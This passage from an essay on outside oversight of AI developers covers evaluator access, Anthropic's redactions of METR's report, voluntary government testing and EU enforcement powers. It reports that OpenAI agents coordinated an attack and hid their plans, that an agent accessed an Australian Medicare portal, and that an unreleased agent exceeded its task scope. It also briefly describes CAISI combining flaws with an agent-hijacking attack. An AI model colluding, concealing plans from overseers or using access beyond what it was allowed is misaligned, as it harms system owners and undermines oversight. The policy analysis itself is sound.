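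A METR report published on 5 November shows how much a company can remove from a report while leaving its conclusions intact. The report came from a separate 11-week study, begun before the embedded evaluators arrived, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR used internal data and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

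METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

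That is a serious reason, and bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn confidential. But bank supervisors decide what to withhold, whereas Anthropic makes that decision about its own review and has a commercial interest in secrecy whether or not it makes anyone safer.

OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the danger of unreleased models is one of the main arguments for having people inside the company. Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

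Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". This is useful because it can reveal the kind of silence that Laffont and Tirole warn about in their model. For example, if OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

### Who can make a developer stop

METR, Accenture and OpenAI's four assessors have no power to halt training or delay a release. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who wrote after METR's November report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold that its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it and decides what to do next, whereas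 a bank whose capital falls below 2 percent of its assets is not free to make such decisions for itself.

Government testers are more independent of the companies but cannot compel them either. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). What is now the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with the US institute.

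These agreements are voluntary, but they have produced useful findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. It kept working on them, which an examiner with a short list of tests might not have done, and combined them with a way of hijacking the agent in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

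The White House accord adds a public promise to what companies were already doing. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may make abandoning outside assessment more embarrassing, but a company can satisfy a general pledge by choosing its own assessor and limiting what is assessed.

American states have begun to go further. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic supported the bill, along with transparency bills in California and New York, and that Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. He wants mandatory third-party testing and a government agency that can block dangerous models, according to the article.

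California legislators have considered two bills on private assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. The public could then complain about lenient auditors, although enrolment would not stop developers from hiring them.

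The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are much less useful against a model that a company trains and uses only inside its American offices. The Commission has also had them for only a few months, which is too short to judge how readily it will use them.

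### A late disclosure and a weaker pledge

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A company needs time to find out what an agent did and whether it took any data, so the delay may have been partly justified. But the Australian government could not protect its system or question OpenAI about the incident until OpenAI chose to tell it. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia complained that reporting such incidents in the United States was still voluntary.

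This was late disclosure by a firm, not forbearance by a supervisor, because the Australian authorities did not know there was anything to act on. An embedded evaluator might have heard about the access in August, when OpenAI did, but would have needed permission to tell anyone outside the company.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy does not commit it to pausing when it has no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be no safer. The argument is plausible, and Amodei's later calls for coordination and for an agency with power over every developer are consistent with it. But it also gives each company a reason to continue as long as any rival does.

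The change resembles the Bank Board's decision to lower its capital requirement in the early 1980s, because both relaxed a safety standard as it became more burdensome to keep. But the analogy fails on the point that matters most here, because the Bank Board was a public supervisor with a duty to protect the insurance fund, whereas Anthropic was revising a promise to itself. No supervisor had the power to enforce that promise, so none was forbearing. The revision also does not show that Anthropic had reached the point where the old policy would have required it to stop.

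### Critical findings and a shelved release

The evaluators have published findings that the companies cannot have welcomed. METR detailed how OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack and tried to keep their plans secret. In November it concluded that Anthropic was speeding up while the company's chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Anthropic employees had claimed in informal polls to be working up to 12 times faster, but METR dismissed the polls as very weak evidence. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast as before.

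In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit suggests that at least one official is willing to confront a leading developer, although the court has not yet tested his claims.

According to ITPro, OpenAI also decided not to release the next version of Astra, its most capable line, because the new agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that oversight works, because OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests.

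None of these reviews, agreements or news reports documents a captured AI overseer. Reuters' account of the negotiations over publication meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's test, because it shows companies trying to limit what evaluators could say. But none of them shows that an evaluator softened or dropped a finding as a result. Anthropic's redactions, for instance, removed METR's evidence but not its conclusions. The arrangements are also very new. METR's team began its employee-like access at Anthropic only in October, whereas a resident inspector can spend years at one reactor site.
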